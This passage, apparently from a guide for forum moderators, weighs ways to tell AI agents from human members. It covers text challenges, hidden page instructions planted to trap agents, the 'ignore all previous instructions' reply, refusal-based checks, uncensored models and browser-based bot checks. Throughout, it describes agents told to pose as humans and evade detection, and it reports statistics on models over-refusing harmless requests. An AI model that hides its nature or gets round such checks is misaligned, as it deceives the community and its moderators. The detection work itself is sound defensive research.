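The last two columns showed how such questions would fail. In 2023 a person had to tell GPT-4 to write the code, but an agent with a code tool can now decide to do so itself. The human scores also look too high. Some questions gave people 10 seconds to count up to 20 copies of a letter in a 30-character string, and a hundred answers without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate of about 3%.

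FLAIR also included questions that are easy for models and hard for people, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers. People got 2% of these right and GPT-4 got 99%. Such questions catch only an agent that answers as well as it can, because an agent told to pose as a person can say that it doesn't know.

Gressel and colleagues tested nine leading models of August 2024 with 165 implicit challenges and 45 explicit ones, made by writing five versions of each of 33 implicit and nine explicit techniques. Some of the implicit techniques borrow from attempts to get forbidden content out of models. Each model played a car salesman and a scammer posing as a tax official, both with and without instructions to evade detection. A script checked the answers to explicit challenges, and GPT-4o judged the replies to implicit ones. To check GPT-4o's verdicts, the researchers labelled the models' replies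 by hand as "AI" or "human". GPT-4o matched 92.8% of their labels, averaged over the two categories.

Explicit challenges exposed the models 78.4% of the time and implicit ones 22.9%. Instructions to evade cut the average exposure from 43.2% to 21.3% for the salesman and from 42.5% to 28.8% for the scammer. These averages mostly reflect the implicit challenges, which make up four fifths of the set. Exposure also varied widely by model. As a salesman, Gemini 1.5 Pro was exposed in 85.8% of conversations without the instructions and 43.5% with them, compared with 22.9% and 9.0% for GPT-4o.

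The 78.4% reflects more than inability, because models often ignored the question and carried on selling cars, which counted as exposure. They did better when solving such tasks was their only instruction. A human salesman might also ignore a request to count the digits in 50821 that are greater than 2, but the comparison with people did not test this. The human participants solved the questions as CAPTCHAs, without playing a role.

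Ninety-three people took part in that comparison through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, but the researchers rejected 37 of them for finishing too fast or apparently using AI. The rest answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for the best model.

In a separate study, 41 paid participants played the salesman or the scammer and replied to implicit challenges. The judge classified 52% of the replies as AI, and the researchers found from reading them that 20 of the 41 participants had used a model. Some had answered fluently in Hmong and Zulu, or in base64. With those 20 removed, the judge still misclassified 11% of human replies, typically terse ones such as "good" and "sure". Terse replies are normal in a chat channel, so the false positive rate could easily be higher on a forum.

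These error rates are enough to calculate likelihood ratios, here with 5% of accounts being agents:

| Result in 2024 | Models | People | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the account is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an explicit challenge | 78.4% | 22% | 3.6 | 16% |
| Falls for an implicit challenge | 22.9% | 11% | 2.1 | 10% |

So even in 2024, a moderator who banned accounts for one wrong answer would have banned about five people for every agent.

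### How newer models do

Nobody appears to have rerun the 210 prompts on newer models, so the evidence has to come from similar questions.

The closest test to questioning a suspected agent is a letter-counting test by Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They asked six models five questions, 100 times each, without tools. The models answered 80.3% correctly with reasoning off and 99.3% with it on. GPT-5.4 failed all 100 attempts to count the w's in the invented word "waspbewwy" without reasoning and got all 100 right with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 made no mistakes in either setting, because they usually spelled the word out in their answers. GPT-5.4 spelled it out in its hidden reasoning, which a moderator would not see.

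With reasoning on, models fail about 0.7% of these questions. If people failed even 2%, they would give wrong answers about three times as often as models, so a wrong answer would be evidence that the account belongs to a person.

Other explicit questions have also become less useful for detecting models. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that almost all models compare numbers perfectly, so they should be able to answer the once-popular question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models simple tasks that economists use to measure effort. The models averaged 94.1% at decoding letters with a table, a task much like FLAIR's replacement questions. Asking them to behave like a human participant made no detectable difference, so playing a role may distract newer models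 less than it did those of 2024.

Some questions stayed difficult for models longer. In the same study, models averaged only 27.2% at counting the zeros in a picture of a 150-cell table, though Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 85%. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reported in April that the best model still averaged only 0.16% success on ASCII art over 250 samples. That figure is doubtful, since a single success in 250 would already be 0.4%, and it may be a typo for 16%.

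Small models are still easy to catch. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that older open models such as Llama 3.2 counted letters with about 33% accuracy, no better than guessing. Larni and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters stated the length of a string correctly 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of the time. Reasoning does not always help, and it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. An operator whose main problem is spam from cheap local models could still find these questions somewhat useful.

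A useful question must defeat simple programs as well as models, and people must be willing to answer it. None of the models Larni and colleagues tested scored above 6.75% at copying out the text between two character positions in a long document. But few people would count through hundreds of characters to join a forum, and a short program can extract the text instantly.

### Questions without a right answer

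*Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) uses 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, the regular errors in human judgement. One asks how many different committees of two can be formed from ten people. Another asks whether an English word is more likely to start with r or to have r as its third letter. A classifier learns which combinations of answers are typical of people, without marking any answer right or wrong, so people do not have to outperform models.

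The study used answers from 914 people and 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, and always tested the classifier on a model it had not seen in training. The mean AUC was 0.993, even with only three questions. Against a survey-taking system built to impersonate people, the AUC was 0.983. This is the best recent result for any kind of question in this section, but an AUC of 0.983 can still leave many agents undetected. If the scores for people and agents formed bell curves of equal width, an operator who accepted a 0.5% false positive rate would catch about two thirds of the agents.

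The human participants all came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid research, and members of a particular forum may answer differently. The study also did not test a model fine-tuned on people's answers to these questions, which is the kind of model most likely to evade detection.

Questions can also help identify the model behind an agent. *CAPTA* (2026) places selected questions in the CAPTCHA step for this purpose and needs only a few exchanges. This is useful once an operator knows the visitor is an agent.

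### Instructions hidden in a page

An operator can hide an implicit challenge in the code of a sign-up page, where people don't normally see it. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested such challenges on nine agent set-ups. Each took a survey 40 times, with instructions to pass as a person and ignore embedded commands.

Three hidden instructions telling the agent to reveal its prompt caught none of the 360 runs. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) had recommended such requests for catching more advanced models, but it also warned that most advanced systems already filtered them.

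Another instruction, in a box too small to display its text, told the agent to say that its favourite ice cream flavour was mango. It caught every run of the five set-ups that used an open-source browser framework, which read the page's code but took no screenshots. It caught none of the four closed commercial agents, which also looked at the page as an image. Two similar instructions, worded differently and hidden in other ways, caught only one run in total. An operator therefore can't assume that a trap will work because a similar one did.

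A mention of mango is strong evidence of an agent, since a person is unlikely to bring it up by chance, but its absence does little to rule out a commercial agent. The main risk of a false positive comes from screen readers, which may read the hidden text aloud to blind members.

It is also easy to ask an account whether it is an AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that browser agents were often honest about this. The question is much less useful when an agent has been told to hide that it is an AI. In the survey by Rilla and colleagues, agents in one set-up admitted using AI in 40% of runs, and those in the other eight did so in 8% or fewer.

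### "Ignore all previous instructions"

Social media users test suspected bots by replying "ignore all previous instructions" and adding a silly request. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes, traces the tactic to September 2022, when a user told a bot that promoted remote work to threaten her. It answered, "We're coming for you and we're going to work remotely!" The tactic became widely known in 2024. WBUR's *Ignore all previous instructions, continue messing with the bots* (2024) features Toby Muresianu, who had received a trollish response to a joke about President Biden. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) showed accounts from the suspected Green Cicada network on X whose replies to such prompts had revealed them as bots.

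These cases show that the trick can work, but not how often. People share screenshots of the bot that wrote a poem, but not of the hundreds that ignored the request. If users tried the reply on 10,000 agents and it worked on one in 200, they would have 50 screenshots to share, even though the check detected only 0.5% of the agents.

A failed attempt does not show that the account belongs to a person, either. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) warn in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* that users may take a bot that resists for a person. By the 2024 figures above, resisting an implicit challenge has a likelihood ratio of about 0.87, which lowers the probability that an account is an agent only from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 23. People can also play along for fun, so a member who answers with a cupcake recipe may still be a person.

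Some examples may not be real. Day and colleagues reproduce the best-known screenshot, in which an account posting Russian propaganda supplies a cupcake recipe, but label it unverified. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) describes a related case from June 2024, when an X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll whose ChatGPT credits had run out. OpenAI found that its models could not have produced the message, which contained invalid code and got the model's name wrong. The original post had five reposts and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. A moderator who receives such a screenshot should look for the original exchange before acting.

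### When to retire a question

A question is useful only while agents fail it clearly more often than people do. To check this, an operator can give fresh versions of it to current models and to people, then divide the models' failure rate by the people's. The models should have reasoning and tools switched on and be told to pose as a person. If cheap bots are a problem, a small open model should be tested separately, because an average across models could hide that the question works only on the small one.

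For illustration, suppose the operator tests 200 agent runs and 200 people, and repeats the agent runs after a new model comes out:

| Test | Agents failing | People failing | Likelihood ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 30 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.5 to 6.0 |
| After the release | 14 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.6 to 3.1 |

The operator should retire the question after the second test, since the ratio is close to one and the data no longer show that agents fail more often. A busy forum may want to stop earlier, because at a ratio of 3 and a base rate of 5%, six in seven of the accounts that fail are people. If the ratio drops below one, flagging accounts that answer correctly won't solve the problem, because an agent can make mistakes on purpose.

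Belotti and colleagues found that, with one exception, each new release outperformed its predecessor in the same product line, so the questions are worth testing again after every major release. Tests on people need repeating less often, but they should include members who write in a second language.

The operator also has to make sure that the human participants write their own answers. If half of them secretly use a model, as 20 of 41 did in 2024, their failure rate moves towards that of the agents, and the operator may drop a question that still works. Long-standing members whom the moderators know personally are a safer choice than anonymous paid participants.

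## Requests that safety-trained models refuse

Besides testing abilities such as letter counting, a moderator can ask for an insult, a crude joke or an opinion that breaks the rules of polite conversation. In theory, a person can comply and a safety-trained model will refuse. In 2023 such requests gave players of a very large online game a small advantage. Today an agent's operator can avoid the check by choosing a model that complies. The check also requires members to behave in ways that most forums forbid.

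Many people seem to think of rudeness as human. The cognitive scientists John McCoy and Tomer Ullman asked 1,089 people for a single word that would show they were human, according to ScienceAlert. Another 2,405 people then compared pairs of the most popular words, believing that a machine had chosen one of each pair. IFLScience reports that the most convincing word was "poop" and the least convincing was "robot".

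### What refusal training leaves behind

A language model trained only to continue text will continue almost anything, including abuse, so developers train it further. Testers look for harmful requests that the model still answers, people or other models rate its replies, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. For a harmful request, the highly rated reply is usually a refusal, so the model develops a general tendency to decline such requests. This tendency is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Telling the model to pose as a plumber from Leeds doesn't change its weights, so it may still refuse to insult anybody while playing that role.

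Early refusal training also affected harmless questions. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, including one about where to buy a can of coke. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them, GPT-4 6.4% and a small model from the French company Mistral 0.8%. Nearly all of GPT-4's refusals used the same short apology. Llama 2's rate fell to 14% without Meta's standing instructions, so a good part of its behaviour already depended on them.

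These mistaken refusals were the most useful part of the test for a moderator, because no member would mind a question about a can of coke. They have nearly disappeared. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that current models refuse only 0.4–2.8% of the XSTest questions. A moderator now generally has to ask for something that a model has a better reason to refuse, and a person may refuse it for the same reason.

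### "Human or Not?"

The largest body of evidence on such requests comes from a game that the Israeli company AI21 Labs ran in 2023. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month and made over 10 million guesses. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, then guessed which it was. Players had 20 seconds to write each message, with a limit of 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five.

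The bots ran on GPT-4, AI21's own Jurassic-2 and models from Cohere. They were agents told to pose as people, and each had instructions to play a character with a name, a job and a home town. Some made spelling mistakes, and some left the chat when a player wrote something offensive.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games, with 60% correct against bots and 73% against people. The researchers then looked at chats in which players had used particular tactics:

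| What the player did | Recognised bots | Recognised people | Was recognised as human by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| Made requests that models usually refuse (32,000 chats) | 64.9% | 74.8% | 85.1% |
| Was rude or vulgar (470,000 chats) | 63.6% | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| Was excessively polite (270,000 chats) | 52.2% | 80.9% | 69.2% |

Players who made such requests identified bots about 5 percentage points more often than average, while their human partners recognised them as human 12 points more often. The partner therefore learned more about the asker from the request than the asker learned about the partner. This helps people who want to show that they are human, but it is less useful to moderators, who need to identify others.

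Measured by likelihood ratio, players who made such a request did only slightly better than players overall. They said "bot" to 64.9% of bots and 25.2% of people, a ratio of 2.6, compared with 2.2 across all games. If 5% of accounts were agents, a verdict of "bot" would raise the probability that an account was an agent to 12% at the first ratio and 10% at the second. The requests may not have caused this difference, because players chose their own tactics and those who made such requests may have been better at the game.

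Bots could also be rude themselves. Players correctly identified bots that used vulgar language only 52.1% of the time, close to guessing and lower than the 60% for bots in general.

The game's message filter makes all these results harder to interpret. It removed content it flagged from the bots' replies and ended the chat when it flagged a person's message. A bot that wrote an insult could therefore look as if it had refused, and players saw only the vulgar replies that the filter let through. Many forums have a similar filter, which could delete the reply that a moderator had asked for.

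### What current models refuse

Current models still refuse most plainly harmful requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 such requests and found that they did not comply in 77% of cases, not counting the 2% that a separate safety filter blocked. But most of those requests, such as ones about violent crime, are unusable on a forum, so a moderator needs a request that a model would refuse but a decent person might carry out.

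Models refuse milder requests less consistently. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Call Me A Jerk* that GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained not to insult users, complied with objectionable requests 33.3% of the time even when the researchers didn't try to persuade it. Their follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), used three newer models, and Jordan gives the corresponding figure as 35.3%. In both studies, the models complied this often without a persona or any special training.

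Jordan's own experiment, which is close to asking for an impolite opinion, used 60 questions about which institution of a given kind most deserved a particular criticism. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google named an institution between 3.7% and 58.8% of the time. The range fell to 0–41% when a model had first answered a neutral question on the same topic. This lower range may be the better guide for a moderator, who will usually ask in the middle of a conversation. However, Jordan kept only questions that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts, so a moderator's own questions would probably draw fewer refusals.

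Another mild option is to ask for help evading a silly rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests to evade unjust, absurd or wrongly applied rules, set by authorities ranging from governments to landlords and housing associations. Overall, 75.4% of the replies gave no usable help, as did 59.6% of replies to requests that needed no dangerous knowledge. Such requests look promising for telling models from people, since many people would happily explain how to get round an absurd rule. But the 75.4% includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested a formal complaint, and plenty of people would answer that way too. Neither this study nor those by Jordan and by Li and colleagues put the requests to people, so none provides a false positive rate.

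Refusal rates also depend heavily on which company made the model. On one set of biology prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2%, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused under 1%. Framing matters too, as Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the prompts in their original form and 86.7% under a different framing. A refusal therefore partly reflects which company's model an agent uses, and an agent that answers freely may just be running on another company's model.

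A moderator who looks for "I'm sorry, but I can't" will miss most refusals by newer models. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but the rate had fallen to 0–4% by early 2026. Across all 16 models studied, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and only 6% cited the model's own rules. About 55% offered to help with something else. None hedged, although people often soften a refusal.

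Refusal style also varies by vendor. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a study in which users pressed models to endorse a false sum or write a backdated doctor's note. Google's models cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model, while OpenAI's almost never did.

### What each answer is worth

An account that refuses a request in the way a model would is probably somewhat more likely to be an agent, because few people write that way. But an account that complies gives only weak evidence of being a person, because many models comply too. The figures below are invented to illustrate this. "Unrestricted agents" run on a model whose safety training someone has removed.

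| Reply to a request for a mild insult | People | Safety-trained agents | Likelihood ratio | Unrestricted agents | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 60% | 50% | 0.8 | 90% | 1.5 |
| Ignores it or just says no | 38% | 20% | 0.5 | 8% | 0.2 |
| Refuses with a model's typical explanation | 2% | 30% | 15 | 2% | 1 |

If 5% of accounts are agents and all of them are safety-trained, a refusal typical of a model raises the probability that an account is an agent to 44%. That justifies a closer look but not a ban. Compliance lowers the probability only to about 4%. If the agents are unrestricted, a refusal doesn't help the moderator identify them, and compliance slightly raises the probability that an account is an agent.

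A plain "no" is evidence of a person in both cases, so a moderator who treats every refusal as suspicious would misjudge the most common way people decline.

### How the signal disappears

An agent's refusals are easiest to disguise when its persona permits rudeness. One character in "Human or Not?", a veterinarian from Honolulu, rudely told players to use Google when they asked factual questions. A bot like that can also refuse a request for an insult as a person might, so it doesn't need to comply to pass as human.

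Personas can change people's judgements substantially. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then choose which was human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 36% of the time when it had basic instructions to pass as human, and 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who used slang. The study did not test refusals separately, but it shows that creating a convincing character takes little effort. Some participants chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

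Developers have also reduced unnecessary refusals, though unevenly. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that newer Llama and Qwen models wrongly refused fewer requests than older ones when given a demographic persona, while Google's Gemma 2 refused more than its predecessor. In Pattison and colleagues' study, xAI's Grok-4 helped evade 58% of the bad rules, compared with 7.7% for a small version of GPT-5.4. An operator who wants an agent that rarely refuses can choose a permissive model without altering it.

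Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which can remove most of its refusals. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) reports that refusals on harmful topics disappeared almost entirely after such training.

Ready-made versions are easy to find, so the person running the agent doesn't have to do the training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that had their safety norms removed between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, often so that it would run on a home computer. The researchers also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, and 110 mentioned a connection to the messaging service Telegram. They classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. One commercial model of this kind reportedly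 refuses only 2.2% of requests.

Nobody appears to have tried the refusal check on these models in a controlled test, but it should fail to detect them because they almost never refuse.

An attacker loses little quality by using an uncensored open-weight model. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. The gap can still be large on difficult tasks, such as the TuringSpace puzzles, but forum conversation is much less demanding. As early as March 2025, judges in Jones and Bergen's study picked the open-weight Llama 3.1 as the human in 56% of its contests when it had a persona. Many uncensored models are far smaller than Llama 3.1, though. The most common size is 3 to 8 billion parameters, and models that small may still fail the letter-counting questions described earlier.

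### What the check costs a community

People who decline on principle are the most likely to fail. A member may dislike swearing for religious reasons, be reading the forum at work, or suspect that a stranger who asks for an insult is trying to get them banned. A long, polite explanation will make them look even more like a model.

People already mistake one another for machines. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that interrogators judged real people to be human only 67% of the time. One interrogator was completely certain that a real person was an AI, partly because the person would not say where they grew up. Such accusations can do harm. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a Reddit user who had to defend herself about a dozen times in five months against claims that AI had written her comments, and some of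 those exchanges turned into harassment.

A forum that accepts rudeness as proof of humanity also gives members a reason to be rude. In "Human or Not?", people mistook excessively polite players for bots 30.8% of the time and rude ones 13.3% of the time. Members who noticed this pattern could swear more to avoid being taken for bots. And if moderators may ask for insults, other members will probably copy them and target people who have not agreed to take part. Moderators would then have to decide whether a slur was abuse or an attempt to pass the test.

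The check catches more personal agents than hostile ones. A personal agent that runs on a mainstream model and never hides what it is will often refuse, while a hostile operator can pick a model that won't. Suppose the example forum sent the request to all 100,000 accounts. Of its 5,000 agents, 3,000 are personal agents with responsible owners and 2,000 are hostile and unrestricted. At the invented rates above, typical model refusals would come from 1,900 people, 900 personal agents and 40 hostile ones, so only about one in 70 of the flagged accounts would be hostile.

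A forum can avoid most of these problems by not making such requests. If an account refuses an ordinary request in a thread the way a model would, moderators can treat that as a reason to look more closely, just as they would if they had provoked the refusal. If moderators do ask something, a question about an absurd rule is kinder than a request for an insult, provided that members can decline without being penalised.

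## Invisible checks on the browser and the connection

Invisible checks examine the browser, the network connection and the visitor's movements on the page. Unlike the checks described so far, they don't require the visitor to do anything, so most people never notice them. They stop many simple bots and take almost none of a member's time. They do much worse against an agent in a browser that its owner has used for years, because nearly everything they measure then belongs to the owner.

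### What a page can learn without asking

When a browser requests a page, it sends headers, which are short lines of text giving its name and version, its preferred language and usually its operating system. The server also sees the network address the request came from. A script on the page can then read the time zone, the screen size and the installed fonts, and can measure small differences in how the device draws a test image or processes sound. Together these details form a browser fingerprint, which is often distinctive enough to recognise a returning device without a cookie.

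Some scripts look for traces of automation software. For example, a program-controlled browser normally sets a property called navigator.webdriver to true. Other scripts look for contradictions, such as a browser that reports one operating system in its headers and another to a script. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) cites a study in which 20 bot services evaded detection 45–53% of the time. Checking for contradictions cut the evasion rate by nearly half.

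The network address shows roughly whether a visitor connects from a home or a data centre, and vendors keep records of addresses that have sent abuse. But hCaptcha estimates that filters in front of a website are likely to miss over 90% of requests in attacks sent through home connections. Cookies show whether the browser has been used before. The page also receives an event for every pointer movement, click and key press, which can reveal a program that types at perfectly even intervals or always clicks the exact centre of a button.

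### How common the checks are

Gundelach and colleagues visited the home pages of 10,000 popular sites with automated browsers in early 2026. They planted decoy properties that a script would have no reason to read unless it was looking for automation. Of the 7,944 sites that returned usable data, 46% checked for at least one sign of automation that a script would have no other reason to read, and 34% read navigator.webdriver. The true figures are probably higher, since the researchers could not see checks that run on a site's server.

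Far fewer sites acted on what they found. About 15% blocked Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, when it ran without a visible window, compared with about 7% in each of the other three set-ups. Chromium's headers include a label for this mode, and the researchers traced about three quarters of the extra blocks to that label alone. A check that relies on such a label catches only software that hasn't been set up to hide it.

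Every visitor in this University of Bamberg study was automated, although Osmonbekov described it as showing detection systems misfiring on real traffic. The 7% to 15% is the share of sites that blocked a bot, and it does not measure how many people such systems wrongly turn away.

DataDome, which sells bot protection, found that a higher share of sites block bots. It sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 sites, and 65.3% let all ten through, so about a third stopped at least one (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

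Google's reCAPTCHA v3 seems to be the most common choice among sites that use a well-known product. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, searched 350,174 landing pages for four products and found at least one on 35,786 of them. Of these, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3 and 5% used Cloudflare's Turnstile. Gundelach and colleagues, however, found Turnstile's script on twice as many sites as reCAPTCHA's, probably because Cloudflare kept showing their crawler its own challenge pages.

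### From signals to a verdict

A forum that uses reCAPTCHA v3 adds Google's script to its pages. When someone registers or posts, the script obtains a token, which the forum's server sends to Google for verification. Google returns a score between 0.0 and 1.0. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* page describes 0.0 as "very likely a bot" and 1.0 as "very likely a good interaction". The default threshold is 0.5, but the forum decides how to act on the score. Google suggests asking for a second login factor when it is low.

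Google says the score reflects interactions with the site, but Google doesn't publish the formula. The score is not a probability, so 0.3 doesn't mean the visitor has a 70% chance of being a bot. That chance also depends on how many bots visit the forum. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for mobile applications* recommends running the check without acting on it at first, then choosing thresholds from the observed traffic. It also warns that scores in the first seven days may differ from later ones.

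According to Cloudflare, Turnstile runs a series of small tests in the visitor's browser. Some test the browser's functions and quirks, some check for human behaviour, and one makes the device do a short calculation (proof of work). If Cloudflare accepts the results, the visitor receives a token that the forum's server can verify, and the forum has no score to interpret. In the "managed" mode, Cloudflare shows the visitor something to click only when it suspects automation. The other two modes never require interaction.

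With Turnstile, a forum can't choose its own threshold or treat borderline visitors more gently. The proof of work means mass sign-ups need slightly more computing power, but an agent's computer can do the calculation just as well as a member's.

### An agent in its owner's browser

Suppose the volunteer organiser from the earlier example runs an agent in the browser on her own laptop. The headers are genuine, and the fonts and screen size are hers. The request comes from her home network, her cookies go back years, and she is signed in to her Google account. The agent supplies only the clicks and keystrokes, and reading one thread and posting one reply takes few of them. Agents that use real browsers are much harder to distinguish from people by conventional signals, so *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of such software, treats behaviour as critical to detecting them. Traffic statistics also miss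 such agents, because detectors count only traffic that identifies itself or matches a known signature (Fortune, 2026).

Agents that run in a company's data centre are easier to notice, at least in large numbers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports a case from the security vendor Cequence. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, new traffic began reaching a telecom carrier's website. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

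A browser update exposed the suspicious traffic, which went from almost no use of the new version to about 98% in 48 hours, as if one company had updated a whole fleet. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt it. This pattern emerged from thousands of visits combined, so a small forum with three such agents would have seen nothing odd. Update timing also wouldn't distinguish an agent on its owner's laptop from the owner, since both get the update at the same time.

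Invisible checks may therefore cause the most trouble for agents whose owners have nothing to hide. Meta's Muse, for example, works from its virtual machine rather than its owner's everyday browser. Such an agent could sign its requests to show who operates it. Its name alone proves little. In one October week, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent, all from attackers trying stolen passwords.

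### What decided who passed

Ousat and colleagues tested how much the browser matters. They built seven login pages, each with a different check, and kept them online for more than eight months so that the checks could adjust to normal traffic. They ran four agents in four versions of the browser, with 20 attempts for each combination. Because each agent clicked and typed the same way throughout, any change in its results had to come from the browser.

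| Browser | Agents that passed reCAPTCHA v3 | Agents that passed invisible Turnstile |
|---|---|---|
| The automated browser supplied with the agent | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Genuine Chrome in a private window | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Genuine Chrome with a new Google account | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Genuine Chrome with a long-used Google account | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Without the established account and its browsing history, every agent scored 0.1 on reCAPTCHA v3. With them, successful runs scored between 0.7 and 1.0, and the few failures happened because the agent did not finish the login. Changing the language model behind the agent did not affect the verdict. One pairing of model and agent completed only 55% of its logins, but every completed login scored at least 0.9, whichever model the agent used.

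With Turnstile, by contrast, two agents failed only in their own automated browsers, one passed everywhere, and one failed everywhere. The researchers attribute that last result to how the agent entered text and clicked. Overall, an authentic software environment therefore mattered more than behaviour, but behaviour still affected the Turnstile results. Results for the invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2 are less clear because the paper's table shows two of the four agents passing with the established account, while a passage in the text reports that all four passed.

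The tests used only desktop Chrome on the researchers' own pages, and either vendor may have changed its scoring since. A person in a private window or without a Google account also lacks the history that the rejected agents lacked, so the checks might reject that person too. Natural pointer movements might raise the person's score, but the study can't show by how much because no people took part in the comparison.

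It also tested seven commercial services that solve checks for a fee. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time, and the six that offered Turnstile always passed it too. Against reCAPTCHA v3 they succeeded in only 23% of attempts on average, and the best reached 63%. A score tied to the visitor's own session is harder to outsource than a puzzle. But an attacker who has a trusted account can reuse it at no extra cost per attempt. The paper suggests tying trust to a device through attestation, which would make it harder to transfer.

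### What the vendors' own tests found

In October 2026 the company Proof of Human published a benchmark of five bot-detection products, including one it sells. It ran three AI agents and two scripted bots against each product, 20 times each. hCaptcha caught 0–16% of each AI agent's runs, and Turnstile caught none. reCAPTCHA v3 caught 72–100% of each AI agent's runs, but none by a scripted browser disguised as an ordinary one.

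That last result suggests that reCAPTCHA v3 was not measuring intelligence or even lifelike behaviour, since a fixed script is cruder than an agent. This fits the findings of *Broken Gates*, where an agent in an unfamiliar browser would have scored 0.1. A high detection rate in a test that uses unfamiliar browsers may therefore not carry over to agents in their owners' browsers.

The samples are small. If a product catches none of 20 runs, its true detection rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Rates of 16% and 72% are impossible with exactly 20 runs, so some runs presumably did not count.

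An operator also needs to know how many people each product wrongly flagged. On a forum where 5% of accounts are agents, reCAPTCHA v3 would catch 72% of those agents at its lowest detection rate. If it also flagged 1% of people, 79% of the flagged accounts would be agents, but that share would fall to 27% if it flagged 10% of people.

*Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, an earlier benchmark the company published under the name Roundtable, tested five products on 150 sessions each, split equally between simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. The company's own product came first with a detection rate of 87%. A Product Hunt listing gives 69% for Google and 33% for Cloudflare. These figures average over the three kinds of bot, so a product that caught every simple script and nothing else would also have scored 33%. Turnstile's results in the two benchmarks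 may therefore be closer than they look.

The results for Google's reCAPTCHA v3 are harder to reconcile. Roundtable reported that ChatGPT's agent got past it, and Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* said more generally that it failed to detect agents in real browsers. By October, it caught most of the agents' runs. Google may have improved its scoring, or the agents may have run in different browsers.

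The earlier benchmark had other limits, which Roundtable acknowledged. It used bots in their default configurations and did not measure false positives. It also counted an hCaptcha session as caught if a puzzle appeared and the agent did not solve it. Many agents declined to try, so hCaptcha's score reflected these refusals as well as its ability to detect bots.

Roundtable's *Invisible, continuous verification* page now reports both a 98.8% detection rate and a 0.2% false positive rate for its product. If 5% of accounts were agents, 96% of flagged accounts would be agents. However, the reliability of the 0.2% figure depends heavily on how many people were tested. One error among 500 people would give that rate, but a sample that small would also be compatible with a true rate of almost 1%.

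Another vendor, Resemble AI, reported in October that its detector caught at least 98.8% of disguised agents, while six widely used tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8%. Rijo (2026) points out in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that the company published no sample size, no list of agents and no false positive rate. Readers therefore can't tell whether the detector recognises agents well or just flags most visitors.

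Operators can make a similar mistake with their own logs. In *Why we use CAPTCHAs*, Ullrich (2026) found that only one of about 300 requests passed Turnstile on his site and concluded that 99.7% came from bots. He counted every failed request as a bot's, although he noted a false positive on the login page.

### What the checks cost in privacy

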